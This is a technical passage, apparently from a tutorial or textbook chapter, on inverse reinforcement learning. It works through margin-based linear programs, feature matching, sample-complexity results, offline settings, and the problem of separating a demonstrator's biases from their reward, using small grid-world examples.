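Ng and Russell's remedy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* was to look for the reward that best separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives. For a known policy $\pi_D$ and state rewards, their first algorithm solves

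$$\max_R \; \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne \pi_D(s)} \left[ \big(P_\pi(s) - P_a(s)\big)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \right] \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

subject to

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \;\text{ for every action } a, \qquad |R(s)| \le R_{\max} \;\text{ for every state } s.$$

Here $P_\pi(s)$ and $P_a(s)$ are the rows of the transition matrices that belong to state $s$. The square bracket measures how much better off the agent is, one step later, after the demonstrator's action than after action $a$. Taking the minimum over $a$ compares the demonstrator's action with the second-best one, and the result is the margin at $s$. The algorithm adds up these margins over all states. (Cevher's slides define the margin as a difference in $Q$, which is smaller by a factor of $\gamma$. This only changes the scale of $\lambda$.)

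The next term is an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, where the user sets $\lambda$. It tends to leave only a few states with a nonzero reward. The inequality with the matrices is the optimality condition from the previous section. The bound $R_{\max}$ is necessary because doubling the reward doubles the whole objective, which could otherwise grow without limit. Zhu and colleagues point out that the value of $R_{\max}$ affects only the size of the rewards, not which of them are nonzero.

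The minimum and the absolute value are not linear, but a standard trick replaces both with new variables and linear constraints. For each state, a new variable $t_s$ must be no larger than the bracket for any alternative action. Maximising the sum of the $t_s$ makes each one equal to the smallest bracket for its state. A second variable $u_s$ must be at least $R(s)$ and at least $-R(s)$, so minimising it makes it equal to $|R(s)|$. The result is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints.

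In the two-state world with $R_{\max} = 1$, the margin is $R(B) - R(A)$ in both states, so the objective is

$$2\big(R(B) - R(A)\big) - \lambda\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)|\big).$$

Raising $R(B)$ from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the total margin and $\lambda$ to the penalty. Lowering $R(A)$ from 0 to −1 does the same. If $\lambda$ is below 2, both changes improve the objective, so the solution is $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$. If $\lambda$ is above 2, neither change does, and both rewards stay at 0. A penalty meant to keep the reward simple can therefore bring back the all-zero reward that the margins were supposed to rule out.

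With bounds of −1 and 1, the true pair in this example, 0 and 1, never comes out as the unique answer. It does if the observer happens to know that rewards can't be negative and sets the bounds at 0 and 1. The demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases, so the answers differ only because of the bounds.

With three rooms, $\lambda$ has more to do. The objective is

$$3\big(R(B) - \max(R(A), R(C))\big) - \lambda\big(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|\big).$$

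Lowering the rewards for A and C together from 0 to −1 adds 3 to the objective, but the penalty subtracts $2\lambda$. The algorithm therefore returns rewards of −1, 1 and −1 for A, B and C when $\lambda$ is below 1.5, 0, 1 and 0 when it is between 1.5 and 3, and 0 for all three when it is above 3.

### Choosing λ, and two grids

A natural choice is the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't make the reward zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues derive a value at which $R = 0$ becomes optimal. Roughly, it is the steepest rate at which the sum of margins changes with any single state's reward, measured at $R = 0$. It is 2 for the two states and 3 for the three rooms. They approximate it by binary search, solving the problem for a $\lambda$ in the middle of a range, then moving up if the answer is nonzero and down if it is zero, until they are just below the threshold. In the three rooms this finds 0,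 1 and 0, the sparsest reward that explains anything. In the two-state world it finds −1 and 1, although 0 and 1 is sparser.

Ng and Russell tried the algorithm on a 5×5 grid with a reward in only one square. Their plots, reproduced in The Gradient, show the recovered reward getting simpler as $\lambda$ increases. Zhu and colleagues used a 16×16 grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stay, with a 10 percent chance of a random move. They set $\lambda = 2$ and $R_{\max} = 100$, and the solver took 1.65 seconds. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the demonstrator's in 94 percent of the squares.

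The constraints make the demonstrator's action optimal in every square, so it is odd that the figure is below 100 percent. Apart from rounding errors in the solver, the mismatches in about 15 of the 256 squares must be ties, where another action is equally good under the recovered reward. That reward is therefore probably degenerate in part. The objective permits this because it sums the margins across states, so margins of 2 and 0 in two states count as much as margins of 1 and 1.

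Zhu and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of 0.85 between the recovered and the true reward, and expect a random reward to score about 0. That expectation is reliable only for rewards whose values are scattered around zero. In the two-state world, the true reward is 0 and 1. The algorithm's reward of −1 and 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, and so does the degenerate reward of 1 in both states.

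### Why should the true reward have a large margin?

Nothing in the demonstrator's behaviour implies that the true reward has large margins. Suppose the true rewards in the three rooms are 0, 1 and 0.9. The margins then add up to only 0.3, whereas they add up to 3 under the algorithm's answer of 0, 1 and 0. That answer gives rooms A and C the same reward, so an agent with the learned reward has no reason to choose C over A if room B is locked. The algorithm in effect assumes that every choice was clear, but people often choose between options that are almost equally good. Komanduru and Honorio describe the large margin and the sparse reward as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution, which seems fair.

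The case for sparsity is no stronger. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a process that never ends, but it can change the sparsity penalty. Rewards of 0 and 1 have an absolute sum of 1, but adding 1 to each raises that sum to 3. The penalty therefore depends on where zero is set, which can't be inferred from behaviour. Sparse rewards are plausible for tasks with a single goal, but less so for driving, where speed and distance matter at every moment. The 5×5 grid and the moving-target task both had exactly one rewarded square, so they tested the heuristic where it was most likely to be right.

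A better argument for margins is that they protect against the observer's errors. An observer who estimates the transition probabilities from data will get them slightly wrong, and a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy only slightly better than the alternatives may then make some other policy optimal in the real environment. Komanduru and Honorio require every margin to be at least 1 and choose the reward with the smallest absolute sum that meets this requirement. This rules out the zero reward and leaves no $\lambda$ to set. Among rewards whose absolute values add up to 1, take the one whose smallest margin, over all states and alternative actions, is largest, and call that margin $\beta$. They prove that if the errors in the constraints' coefficients are at most $\beta/2$, the demonstrator's policy is still optimal in the real environment under the learned reward. In the two-state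 world, $\beta$ is 1.

This makes a margin a useful safeguard, but it doesn't bring the reward any closer to the true one. In the two-state world, rewards of 0 and 1 meet the margin requirement, as do −1 and 0 and every pair in between. The method also needs a demonstrator whose policy can be strictly best, which excludes the one who walks back and forth. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a softer version, a quadratic program with a slack variable for each state and action, which allows some of the required margins to be violated for a penalty.

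*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) compares the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random, instead of with the second-best action. It proposes maximising the gap between their returns, since random behaviour is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are equally good. A positive gap rules out constant rewards but not ties. In the three rooms, with a random starting room, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 put the demonstrator 3 points ahead of the random agent even though they tie A with B. Maximising the gap with rewards between 0 and 1 breaks the tie, but it chooses 0, 1 and 0 again and so makes the same mistake about room C.

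### Margins that grow with the difference in behaviour

A fixed margin treats a driver who keeps ten centimetres further left like one who drives into a wall. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, scales the required margin by how different the behaviour is. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are known measurements of a state. Write $w$ for the weights and $\mu(\pi)$ for the feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under policy $\pi$. The method looks for small weights that satisfy

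$$w^\top \mu(\pi_D) \;\ge\; w^\top \mu(\pi) + m(\pi_D, \pi) - \xi \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

where $m$ measures the difference between the two policies and $\xi \ge 0$ is slack that the method pays for. Martin's lecture suggests the Hamming distance for $m$, which is the number of states where the two policies choose different actions.

In the two-state world, let the features record which state the agent is in, so that the weights are simply $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, and let $d = R(B) - R(A)$. Starting from A and allowing no slack, the three alternatives give

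- stay in both states: $9d \ge 1$
- switch in both states: $4.26d \ge 1$
- stay at A, switch at B: $9d \ge 2$

Zero and the other constant rewards fail all three, and $d$ must be at least 0.235. The list also shows a flaw in the Hamming distance. An agent that starts at A and stays there behaves the same whatever it would do at B, yet the required margin is 1 in one case and 2 in the other. Counting only the states that the agent visits avoids this.

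The method assumes that behaviour is worse the more it differs from the demonstration. But two routes along parallel streets can differ at every junction and take the same time. In the three rooms, "always go to C" differs from "always go to B" in all three states, so the method requires a large margin between them even if C is nearly as good. Slack can absorb such cases, but if the penalty for using it is small, the weights shrink back towards zero.

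### Slack on actions nobody demonstrated

Kim and colleagues put the margin on individual actions instead of whole policies. For the state values $v(s)$ that make a reward $r(s,a)$ feasible, they add the requirement that

$$v(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\, v(s') \;\ge\; \delta$$

for every state-action pair that no demonstrator ever took, with $\delta > 0$. They call this a standard construction for a single optimal demonstrator. Their own contribution is to extend it to several imperfect ones.

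For a single optimal demonstrator, their theorem implies that a policy spending a fraction $f$ of its discounted time on undemonstrated pairs falls short of the optimum by at least $\delta f$, which rules out constant rewards. With several imperfect demonstrators, the guaranteed shortfall is $\delta f$ minus the smallest of the declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. If that limit is 0.1 and a policy spends 30 percent of its time on undemonstrated pairs, the theorem guarantees nothing unless $\delta$ is above about 0.33.

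The constraint treats the absence of a demonstration as evidence that an action is bad. If two routes are equally good but everybody in the recording took the same one, the other counts as worse. If the recording begins at B in the two-state world, both actions at A count as undemonstrated, so any time spent at A counts as a loss.

A large $\delta$ can even exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues require the rewards of all state-action pairs to add up to 1, so the true reward in the two-state world becomes 0.5 for each action at B and 0 for each action at A. Its slack is 0.45 on both undemonstrated actions. A reward for copying the demonstrator, with 0.5 for switching at A, 0.5 for staying at B and 0 for anything else, has a slack of 0.5. Setting $\delta = 0.48$ therefore excludes the true reward but admits the copying reward.

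Kim and colleagues also describe a constraint based on evidence about the quality of demonstrations rather than a guess about untried actions. Suppose the observer knows that Ann's demonstrations are better than Ben's by at least 0.1, and Ben's are better than Carl's by at least 0.2. Any reward consistent with both comparisons must separate the best policy from the worst by at least 0.3, which no constant reward can do.

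## When the optimal policy is known only from recordings

Ng and Russell's first algorithm needs the demonstrator's action in every state, but an observer usually has only a finite set of recordings. Even if the demonstrator is optimal, the recordings contain sampling error, because by chance it may visit some states more or less often than it would in the long run. The recordings also don't show what the demonstrator would do in states it never visited. More recordings from the same starting point reduce the sampling error, but they may not include any new states.

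Suppose the two-state world gains a third state, C. Neither A nor B leads to C, but an agent that starts at C can stay there or go to B. The demonstrator would go to B. For that to be the right choice, B's value, $10R(B)$, must be at least C's value, $R(C) + 9R(B)$, which simplifies to $R(B) \ge R(C)$. An observer who knew what the demonstrator would do at C could add this condition.

If every recording starts at A, this condition cannot be met, because even a million recordings will all show one step at A and then B forever. Rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit them, and so do 0, 1 and 5. The difference doesn't affect an agent that starts at A. But an agent that starts at C and optimizes the second reward stays there, and if the first reward is the true one, it collects nothing instead of 9. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022)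 gives the general result that two rewards that fit the demonstrations can have different optimal policies only in states the demonstrations never reach.

Recordings can still be informative about the reward of a state that the demonstrator never enters but could have entered. In the three-room world, a demonstrator who starts in B and stays there gets a return of $10R(B)$. It could have moved to C and remained there for a return of $R(B) + 9R(C)$. Its choice to stay therefore implies $R(B) \ge R(C)$, provided the observer knows that the door to C was open.

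Melo, Lopes and Ferreira (2010), in *Analysis of Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Demonstrations*, studied which rewards remain possible when the observer has only an incomplete policy. A reward fits if at least one way of filling in the missing actions makes the whole policy optimal. The set of rewards that fit may then not be convex, and IRL is tractable because of that convexity. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction and the recording ends. The left road leads to the beach or the shops, the right road only to the office, and all three are equally far away. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for the beach, the shops and the office make the left turn optimal, and so do 0, 1 and 0.6. Their average, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, does not, because a driver with that reward would turn right. A single linear program can't describe this set of rewards, although it could describe the set for either completed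 route.

### Feature expectations

An observer can compare policies without knowing them in full by again taking the reward to be a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$. The expected return of a policy is then

$$E\left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi \right) = w^\top \mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E\left( \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \;\middle|\; \pi \right).$$

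The vector of feature expectations, $\mu(\pi)$, is all one needs to know about a policy to compute its return under any weights. The observer can estimate the demonstrator's vector from $m$ recordings by adding up the discounted features in each one and averaging:

$$\hat\mu_D = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi\big(s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

In the three-state world, with one feature per state, the demonstrator's feature expectations from A are 1, 9 and 0. But real recordings end, and one that lasts ten steps gives 1, 5.5 and 0. No policy in this world could produce this estimate, because the three entries add up to 10 for every policy and these add up to 6.5. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) notes that stopping after $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps adds an error of at most $\epsilon$. With a discount factor of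 0.9 and an error of 0.1, that is about 44 steps.

Randomness in the recordings introduces sampling error. If each recording starts at A or B with equal probability, the true feature expectations are 0.5, 9.5 and 0. If seven out of ten recordings happen to start at A, the estimate is 0.7, 9.3 and 0. Quadrupling the number of recordings halves the typical error in the first two entries. The third entry stays at 0 regardless of the number of recordings.

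### Ng and Russell's third algorithm

The third method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* works from recordings of the demonstrator, but it also needs a way to try out other policies. Junchen Zhao (2022), in *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning*, spells out this assumption: the observer can simulate trajectories from the starting state under any policy of their choice. The algorithm then works as follows:

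1. Estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations from the recordings. Pick a random policy and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
2. Find the weights that put the demonstrator furthest ahead of the policies on the list so far.
3. Compute the best policy for the reward with these weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2. Stop after a set number of rounds or when the result is satisfactory.

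Step 2 is a linear program. With policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_j$ on the list, it solves

$$\max_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{j} p\Big( w^\top \big(\hat\mu_D - \hat\mu(\pi_i)\big) \Big) \quad \text{subject to } |w_l| \le 1 \text{ for every weight},$$

where $p(x) = x$ if $x$ is positive and $p(x) = 2x$ if it is negative. Weights under which the demonstrator loses to a policy on the list are therefore allowed, but the loss counts double. Forbidding them outright would be risky because both sides of the comparison are estimates, and a small error could rule out the true reward.

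The original inequality compares the demonstrator with every policy, but this algorithm compares it only with the policies that did best under some earlier guess at the reward. Each round finds the best policy under the current guess, then looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does better than that policy as well as the earlier ones.

In the three-state world, suppose the first policy on the list stays put in every state. The demonstrator's value from A exceeds this policy's by $9R(B) - 9R(A)$, so the linear program returns $R(A) = -1$ and $R(B) = 1$. The best policy for this reward matches the demonstrator's behaviour from A. But $R(C)$ doesn't appear in the objective, so the solver can return any number between −1 and 1 for it. If it returns 1, an agent that starts at C has no reason to leave.

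Ng and Russell tested the algorithm on a continuous version of their 5×5 grid. The agent moved around a unit square in noisy steps of 0.2 and received a reward of 1 in a 0.2 × 0.2 corner region and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm found reasonable solutions using rewards built from two-dimensional Gaussian bumps. Coverage was easy here because the simulator could supply as many demonstrations as the algorithm needed. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the algorithm as not very practical or efficient, but an important first step.

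### Matching the demonstrator without finding its reward

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but gave up on identifying the reward. They wanted a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, whatever that is. For this it is enough to match the feature expectations. If the true weights $w^*$ have absolute values that add up to at most 1, then

$$\left| w^{*\top} \mu(\pi) - w^{*\top} \mu_D \right| \;\le\; \|w^*\|_2 \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\|_2 \;\le\; \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_D\|_2.$$

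A policy whose feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's therefore has a return within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and proving this does not require knowing $w^*$.

Their max-margin algorithm replaces step 2 with the following problem:

$$\max_{w,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to } w^\top \mu_D \ge w^\top \mu(\pi_i) + t \;\text{ for every policy on the list}, \quad \|w\|_2 \le 1.$$

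Here $t$ is the margin by which the demonstrator outperforms the best policy on the list under the weights $w$. The bound on the length of $w$ makes this a quadratic program instead of a linear one, the same problem a support vector machine solves to separate two sets of points. If $t$ is at most $\epsilon$, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for the new weights and adds it to the list.

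When the algorithm stops, for any weights of length 1 or less, some policy on the list has a value at most $\epsilon$ below the demonstrator's. At least one policy is therefore nearly as good as the demonstrator under the true reward, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest that either a person looks through the policies and chooses one, or the agent picks one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

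With the second option, the algorithm can match the demonstrator's performance and still infer the wrong reward. Suppose a demonstrator likes A and B equally. Starting from A, it stays there forever in half of the recordings, and in the other half it goes to B and stays there. Its feature expectations for A and B are 5.5 and 4.5. If the first policy on the list is to stay at A, with feature expectations of 10 and 0, the algorithm chooses weights of −0.71 and 0.71 and adds the policy of going to B, with feature expectations of 1 and 9. No weights now give the demonstrator a higher return than both policies, so the algorithm stops. Choosing between the two policies by coin toss gives the same feature expectations as the demonstrator's, and so the same return under every reward. Yet the weights imply that B is much better than A. If the algorithm had started with the policy of going to B, they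 would have implied the opposite.

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that "we may never recover the expert's reward function". Their guarantee covers only the policy, and only in the environment and from the starting states in which the demonstrator was recorded. In the three-state world, their algorithm gives C a weight of exactly 0, because any weight on C would use up some of the allowed length without increasing the margin. An agent at C then goes to B, which happens to be right, but it would also go to B if the true reward at C were 5.

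With $d$ features, the number of rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2 \epsilon^2} \log \frac{d}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states. If the features can't express the true reward exactly, the loss in performance grows in proportion to the largest error in the reward at any state.

The method was tested on a grid of 128×128 squares, divided into 64 regions of 16×16. Each region had one feature, and only about a tenth of the regions carried a reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30 percent of its moves failed and sent it in a random direction. The method approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few recordings, far fewer than the alternatives needed. One alternative copied the demonstrator's action in every recorded square and acted at random elsewhere, so it needed recordings that covered most of the 16,384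 squares.

The features made the difference. A square that the demonstrator never visited belongs to a region, and the recordings usually contain evidence about that region. This fills the gap in coverage by assuming that the reward is constant within each region, which was true on the grid. If the three-state world had one feature for "A or C" and another for B, the observer would conclude from recordings at A and B alone that C is worse than B, and could not tell if that was wrong.

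Abbeel and Ng also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, from careful driving to hitting as many cars as possible. The algorithm imitated all five, with a person choosing the final policy for each style after 30 rounds. There was no written reward to check the weights against, but most of them made sense. For example, the careful style had negative weights for collisions and for driving off the road.

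### What the estimates cost

Theorems about how much data IRL needs can look contradictory because they differ in what the observer already knows and what the observer wants. Abbeel and Ng want a policy that performs well, while Komanduru and Honorio want one reward that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want the entire feasible reward set. In the table, $n$ is the number of states, $k$ the number of actions, $d$ the number of features, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure.

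| Result | Known beforehand | Data | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Transitions and features | Recordings of the demonstrator | $\frac{2d}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\log\frac{2d}{\delta}$ is enough |
| Komanduru and Honorio | The demonstrator's whole policy | Sampled transitions | Order $\frac{n^2}{\beta^2}\log(nk)$ is enough |
| Metelli and colleagues | The demonstrator's whole policy | Sampled transitions from any state, action and step | Order $\frac{H^3 nk}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + n\right)$ is necessary |

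On the 128×128 grid, with 64 features and a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. To guarantee a return within 10 of the demonstrator's with 95 percent confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 100,000 recordings of the demonstrator. In the experiment, a few were enough. The formula gives a much larger number because the theorem has to hold for the least favourable environment and reward, and the grid was far from that case.

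Komanduru and Honorio assume that the observer knows what the demonstrator does in every state but must estimate where actions lead. Their bound depends on $\beta$, the largest achievable margin, and includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ that the short form in the table omits. They also assume that the agent can reach every state from the start in one step with at least some minimum probability. For the original two-state world, where $\beta$ is 1, the full formula gives about 27 million samples if that probability is one half and the confidence is 95 percent. Someone who knew that the actions always work would need only four observations, one for each state-action pair.

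As the best possible margin $\beta$ shrinks, the required number of samples grows without limit. If every nonzero reward that fits leaves a tie, no finite sample is enough, because the slightest error in the estimated transitions can turn the tie into a strict preference in either direction. Learning from a demonstrator who chooses between nearly equal options therefore takes many samples, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake.

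Metelli and colleagues set a more demanding target. They consider episodes of fixed length, with rewards between −1 and 1 that may depend on the state, the action and the step. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every reward in the true feasible set must lie within $\epsilon$ of some reward in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set within $\epsilon$ of some true one. They prove that any algorithm that meets this standard needs, on some problem of the given size, at least

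$$\frac{1}{1024} \cdot \frac{H^3 nk}{\epsilon^2} \left( \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{n}{5} \right)$$

samples on average. With 10 states, 4 actions, 12 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 3 percent, that is about 25,000. If the transitions are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$. They also show that a very simple method comes close to this limit: sample every combination of state, action and step equally often until the estimates are precise enough.

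The extra $n$ inside the brackets arises because the observer has to recover every feasible reward. To evaluate an action under one particular reward, the observer needs only one average, the expected value of the next state, but to be right about all the feasible rewards at once, it needs the probabilities of all the possible next states.

Metelli and colleagues found a further problem with some common ways of narrowing the set of possible rewards. Suppose a demonstrator always takes the left of two doors. The left door leads to a garden 51 percent of the time and otherwise to a cellar, while the right door leads to each half the time. If the reward depends only on the state, the choice implies that the garden is at least as good as the cellar. But if the observer estimates 49 percent instead of 51, the same choice implies that the cellar is at least as good as the garden. Even a tiny error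 can reverse the conclusion if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 50 percent.

A reward that may depend on the action doesn't have this problem. If the garden is worth 1 and the cellar −1, a bonus of 0.02 for the left door is enough to explain the demonstrator's choice, so a small error in the transitions changes the feasible set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues prove this in general and give counterexamples for three restrictions, which require that rewards depend only on the state, stay the same over time, or have a minimum margin. In the margin example, a small error can leave no feasible reward. So an assumption that reduces underspecification can make the remaining set of rewards much harder to estimate.

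### When the observer cannot collect more data

The sampling method of Metelli and colleagues can visit any state, and in their general setting the observer can also ask what the demonstrator would do there. This removes the coverage problem. In the three-state world, for example, the observer would ask what the demonstrator would do in C.

A simulator removes only half of the problem. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) studies an observer who has a finite set of truncated recordings and can't question the demonstrator again, but can sample the next state for any state and action. In a continuous space, optimality imposes infinitely many conditions, so the method works with randomly sampled state-action pairs. With the simulator, the observer can find out that C leads to B, but not whether the demonstrator would go there.

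In the offline setting, the observer has no simulator either, only previously collected data. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Offline Inverse RL* that the usual feasible reward set is then an unrealistic target, because it requires the demonstrator's policy to be optimal in every state, which can't be established unless the data cover the whole space. They discuss a 2023 preprint by Zhao, Wang and Bai that kept the usual definition but added pessimism, a penalty for whatever the data leave uncertain. The resulting rewards keep the demonstrator's policy nearly optimal even when the data cover only part of the environment.

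Lazzati and colleagues instead require only that the demonstrator's policy be optimal from where it starts, and they bound the feasible set between an inner set and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every way of filling in the missing data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one.

In the three-state world, an observer who has only the recordings from A doesn't know where the untried actions lead. "Stay" at A might lead to C. A reward therefore belongs to the inner set only if $R(B) \ge R(A)$ and $R(B) \ge R(C)$, since otherwise some untried action could lead somewhere better than B. The outer set contains every reward, because the untried actions might all lead to B, in which case the demonstrator's choice made no difference. The true feasible set, $R(B) \ge R(A)$, lies between the two. If somebody else's recordings show where "stay" at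 A and "switch" at B lead, the inner set grows and the outer set shrinks until both equal the true feasible set. Data from a worse agent can therefore be valuable, because an optimal demonstrator never shows what happens after a bad action.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* keeps the offline problem linear by working with the occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state-action pair. This is the same as the feature expectations when every pair has its own feature. The method uses essentially the same slack that Kim and colleagues put on undemonstrated actions, the amount by which an action's value falls short of the value of its state. No action may have negative slack, and the total slack, weighted by the estimated occupancy measure, must stay within a small tolerance that allows for estimation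 errors. If the occupancy measure is exact and the tolerance is zero, the demonstrator's actions must again be optimal in every state it visits.

The weighting allows larger shortfalls in states the demonstrator rarely visits. Starting from A, the demonstrator has an occupancy of 1 for switching at A and 9 for staying at B. With a tolerance of 0.9, staying at B can fall short of the best action by at most 0.1, but switching at A can fall short by as much as 0.9. Both actions at C have an occupancy of zero, so they can fall short by any amount, and $R(C)$ is unrestricted. Restricting it requires a different kind of evidence, and Gleave and Toyer suggest asking the person to compare alternatives. Comparisons can cover states that no demonstration reaches, but they take more effort from the person.

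## When the demonstrator is not optimal

The recordings in the previous section were incomplete, but every action in them was optimal. Real demonstrators also make mistakes. When they do, even a complete recording of their behaviour would not show the optimal policy.

Suppose a recording from the two-state world starts at A. The demonstrator stays there for one step by accident, then switches to B and remains there. An observer who assumes strict optimality must conclude that both actions at A were optimal. Staying is optimal only if $R(A) \geq R(B)$, and switching only if $R(B) \geq R(A)$, so $R(A) = R(B)$. This rules out the true rewards of 0 and 1 and leaves only degenerate state rewards. The observer would reach the same conclusion if the demonstrator switched 999 times and stayed once.

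If the reward can depend on the action, there is another explanation. A bonus of 0.9 for staying at A exactly makes up for the lost step, so both actions are optimal and B can still be the better place. But if the demonstrator stayed by accident, an observer who infers this bonus has mistaken the accident for a preference.

An observer who assumes a soft-optimal policy can attribute the demonstrator's mistakes to chance. This works if the mistakes are random, but many human errors are systematic, so they don't average out however much behaviour is recorded. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods.

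### A planner and a reward

Could an observer infer a person's errors and preferences together, from behaviour alone? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible. Their argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour comes from a reward and a planner together. The planner is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including all of the person's biases.
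2. Observation can reveal at most the policy. Someone who knows the whole policy can already predict every action, so watching longer adds nothing.
3. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy.
4. Preferring the simplest pair does not select the right one.

The third step is easy to prove. For any reward whatsoever, there is a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the observed policy. In the two-state world, all of the following pairs produce "switch at A, stay at B":

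| Planner | Reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: chooses the best policy | 0 at A, 1 at B | Wants B and goes there |
| Fully anti-rational: chooses the worst policy | 0 at A, −1 at B | Wants A and always does the wrong thing |
| Policy-copying: outputs this policy for any reward | Anything, such as 0 and 0 | Acts without regard to what it wants |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for switching at A or staying at B, 0 otherwise | Wants to perform exactly these actions |

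This ambiguity is worse than the one that remains when the observer knows how the demonstrator chooses, because potential shaping does not change the optimal policies, whereas the second row reverses the preference between A and B. Observing the person in more environments may not help, because a policy-copying planner can reproduce their behaviour in all of them.

Suppose somebody has to act on this person's behalf, starting from A, with rewards between −1 and 1. Going to B is 18 points worse than the best policy if the reward is 1 at A and −1 at B, and staying at A is 18 points worse if those rewards are swapped. Tossing a coin between the two limits the expected loss to 9, and no policy can guarantee less. More generally, for any policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half of the largest possible loss, a result Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues.

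### Why simplicity does not help

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A program containing the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can compute the policy by running the planner on the reward. With a few more lines, it can output a pair consisting of a planner that copies this policy and a reward of zero. If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra lines take 50, the policy-copying pair takes at most 10,050.

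This places the degenerate pairs near the minimum, but it doesn't show that the right pair is far from it. If the right pair were the simplest, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would make it far more probable than an explanation 50 bits longer. The argument therefore also depends on the right pair being considerably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture. They point out that an account of someone's biases has to specify how strong each bias is, including, for instance, why anchoring affects the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. Even people who know the behaviour disagree about which parts of it are irrational, and the same person may change their mind if the questions come in a different order. A full account has to settle all these disagreements, which takes information that the policy doesn't contain.

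If people plan towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain something like a planner and a reward. That would weaken the case against simplicity, but simplicity still wouldn't separate the first two rows of the table. A program that searches for the lowest total reward is about as long as one that searches for the highest, and changing the signs of the rewards adds almost no length. Any pair of planner and reward therefore has an opposite that is about as simple and fits the behaviour equally well.

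The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest program, and the theorem would then fail. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as negating a reward, have short programs. This seems reasonable, since choosing a language that favours the right pair would require knowing that pair in advance. They also consider penalising slow programs, but this doesn't exclude the policy-copying pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes their standard degenerate pairs, but one can build others in which the planner copies the policy in some states and the reward favours the observed actions in the rest.

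### Assumptions about error, and evidence beyond behaviour

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake.

One such assumption is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the two-state world, this rules out the anti-rational planner, so a demonstrator who heads for B 71 percent of the time must prefer B. More detailed assumptions draw on psychology. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount the future hyperbolically, which roughly means that a day's delay matters more today than a year from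 now. Such a person may plan to save money next month but then spend it when the month arrives. An observer who knows about this bias need not conclude that the person dislikes saving.

Shah and colleagues tried instead to learn the planner from data, in a separate step from the reward, and ran into considerable practical difficulties. To learn the planner separately, the observer must either already know the reward for some people or tasks, or start with an assumption about how rational people are.

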